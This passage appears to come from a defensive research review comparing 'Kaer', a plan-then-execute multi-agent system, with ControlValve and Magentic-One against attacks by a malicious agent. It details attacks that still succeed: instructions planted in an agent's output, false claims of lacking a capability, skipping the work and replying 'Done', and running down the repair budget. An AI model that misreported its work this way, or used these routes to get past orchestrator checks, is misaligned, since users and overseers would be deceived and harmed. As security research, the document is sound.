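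Each cell in the table gives security first and utility second. Security is the share of attack trials in which the attacker did not achieve their goal, and utility is measured in the trials without an attacker.

| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% / 64.3% | 88.0% / 65.7% | 79.9% / 41.4% |
| Kaer with free text | 75.7% / 74.3% | 76.3% / 60.0% | 72.3% / 51.4% |
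| ControlValve | 69.8% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 34.3% | 78.7% / 54.3% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0% / 91.4% | 47.8% / 78.6% | 50.1% / 84.3% |

On the two GPT models, Kaer stopped more attacks and completed more tasks than ControlValve. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it stopped only ten more of the 820 attacks and completed fewer tasks, so it had no real advantage. Magentic-One completed the most tasks on every model but was by far the easiest to attack.

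Removing ControlValve's rules lowered its security on GPT-5.6 Sol from 69.8% to 42.2% and raised its utility from 54.3% to 75.7%. Rules written before the task starts tend to reject the steps that an unexpected obstacle makes necessary.

The same group designed Kaer and Cintra, and Cintra requires the kind of recovery that Kaer offers and ControlValve restricts. The group did use the ControlValve developers' own code. With only 14 tasks, one task's outcome changes utility by 7 percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence. Some attacks may also have failed because a run stopped early, and readers can't tell this from the utility figures.

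Cintra's malicious agent is a stronger attacker than text planted on a web page, because planted text must first deceive an honest agent. Kaer and its competitors might therefore do better against ordinary injection, but Cintra does not measure by how much. The harder test is still relevant to plan-then-execute designs, because an executor that obeys an injection can act much like a malicious agent.

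### The effect of removing free text

Kaer with free text is the most informative comparison because it differs from Kaer only in giving the planner the failed agent's explanation instead of the listed conditions. The permitted changes and validity conditions stay the same.

The fixed list reduced the number of successful attacks from 199 to 63 on GPT-5.6 Sol, from 194 to 98 on GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 227 to 165 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It lowered utility by 10 percentage points on Sol and on DeepSeek. On Terra, Kaer completed four more trials than the free-text version, a difference that could easily be chance.

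In these trials the malicious agent chose whether to report success or failure. Mallick and colleagues also ran versions in which it always reported success or always reported failure. When it always reported success, the two systems were about equally vulnerable, as expected, because they treat successful outputs identically. When it always reported failure, Kaer had its lowest attack success rate on all three models. The free-text version's rate was roughly twice as high on the GPT models as when the agent always reported success. On DeepSeek its rate stayed about the same, partly because the planner stopped using the malicious agent in nearly half of the trials, so the attack never ran in those trials.

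This is good evidence that attackers can exploit free-text failure reports. It also shows that the four validity conditions are not enough on their own, because the free-text planner had to satisfy them too.

### Attacks that still succeeded

These are attack success rates on GPT-5.6 Sol for seven of the 14 goals:

| Attacker's goal | Kaer | Kaer with free text | ControlValve | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
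| Change a database's validation rules | 5% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Lock the database | 20% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Run a script that sends out files | 7% | 44% | 1% | 83% |
| End the task early | 0% | 0% | 59% | 70% |
| Have a needed agent left out | 0% | 0% | 80% | 54% |
| Move a subtask to a chosen agent | 23% | 54% | 46% | 91% |
| Skip the work unnoticed | 34% | 31% | 17% | 0% |

ControlValve was slightly better than Kaer at preventing database changes and harmful scripts because it checks each instruction against its rules before an agent receives it. But it cannot check an instruction that the orchestrator never gives, so the attacker could often make the orchestrator end the task early or leave out an agent.

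Most successful attacks on Kaer avoided the planner. The malicious agent reported success and put its instruction in its output, which the orchestrator passed to the next agent that needed it. That agent used its own capabilities to follow the instruction, for example by locking the database. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agents obeyed such instructions so often that the script attacks succeeded in more than half of trials. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same weakness when one CaMeL agent's output entered another's instructions.

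False reports also worked. The malicious agent claimed that it lacked a capability, so the planner moved the subtask to an agent that had it, which was the one the attacker wanted. The list restricts what an agent can report about a failure, but the planner still cannot tell whether the failure is real.

The most effective attack on both GPT models was for the agent to skip the work and reply "Done". Kaer accepted this reply because its orchestrator does not assess successful outputs. Magentic-One's orchestrator reads every reply and caught every such case on these models. Hiding agents' text from the planner protects it from instructions in that text, but also prevents it from detecting that the text is empty or wrong.

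Mallick and colleagues therefore tried adding a check. After each reported success, a model compares the output with the instruction and either accepts the output or rejects it with conditions from the same fixed list. An attacker may deceive this model through the output, but the planner still receives only listed conditions. The agent could have reported those conditions itself, so the check gives the attacker no new way to influence the planner.

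In tests with a malicious agent that always reported success, security rose from 86.6% to 96.8% on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 87.0% to 96.8% on Terra, and the number of successful attacks on DeepSeek fell to about a sixth. Most of the remaining attacks moved a subtask to another agent, because the check rejected the bad output and the planner then reassigned the work. Utility hardly changed on the GPT models. On DeepSeek, where honest agents often reported success after making mistakes, completed trials rose from 29 to 38 out of 70, matching ControlValve. The paper reports no attacks written specifically to fool the check.

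An attacker who knows the list and its suggested repairs could also exploit them. A malicious agent might repeatedly report that an input is missing to get the planner to connect it to one earlier subtask after another and give it their outputs. The user doesn't need to approve this if the capabilities are already allowed. Mallick and colleagues acknowledge that Kaer "constrains rather than prevents" this attack, but they don't measure how often it works. Condition (c) still limits whose outputs the agent can receive, the repair budget limits the number of attempts, and the planner may give the subtask to another agent.

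A malicious agent can also stop a task by failing until the repair budget runs out, unless the planner replaces that agent first. None of Cintra's goals is simply to prevent a result, so the security figures do not measure how often this would succeed.

### Failures that the list cannot describe

Kaer solved the same eight of the 14 tasks on both GPT models. Four of those eight involved unreliable agents or tools. When a tool failed, Kaer usually ran the subtask again. When an agent lacked a capability or an input, the planner could often find the right repair in the registry and the existing plan. On the tasks with unknown steps or data, it resolved about half of these failures on Sol and fewer on Terra.

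Most of the other six tasks depended on a fact that an agent discovered while working, such as where the data was. The agent could report that it had not found the information, but could not pass on the clue about where to look next. The planner then tried other repairs, often received the same condition again, and eventually used up the budget. The free-text version and Magentic-One completed such tasks because their planners could read the location's name.

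In one of the six, the user wanted a summary of a month's customer complaints, which were split between a mailbox and a document store. The first plan did not cover every source. Each agent completed its subtask and reported success, so Kaer never replanned.

A stronger model did not help Kaer with these tasks. It completed about 65% of them on both GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, while every competing system completed more on Sol, with Magentic-One rising from 78.6% to 91.4%. Better planners may reduce the loss from a fixed plan, but Kaer's planner lacks information that it often cannot infer, however capable it is.

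A list could include some of the typed values that Jacob and colleagues use, such as the number of a known data source. This might recover a few of the lost tasks without allowing free text, but nobody has tested it in Kaer. It would not help with a source that was missing from the list when the task began.
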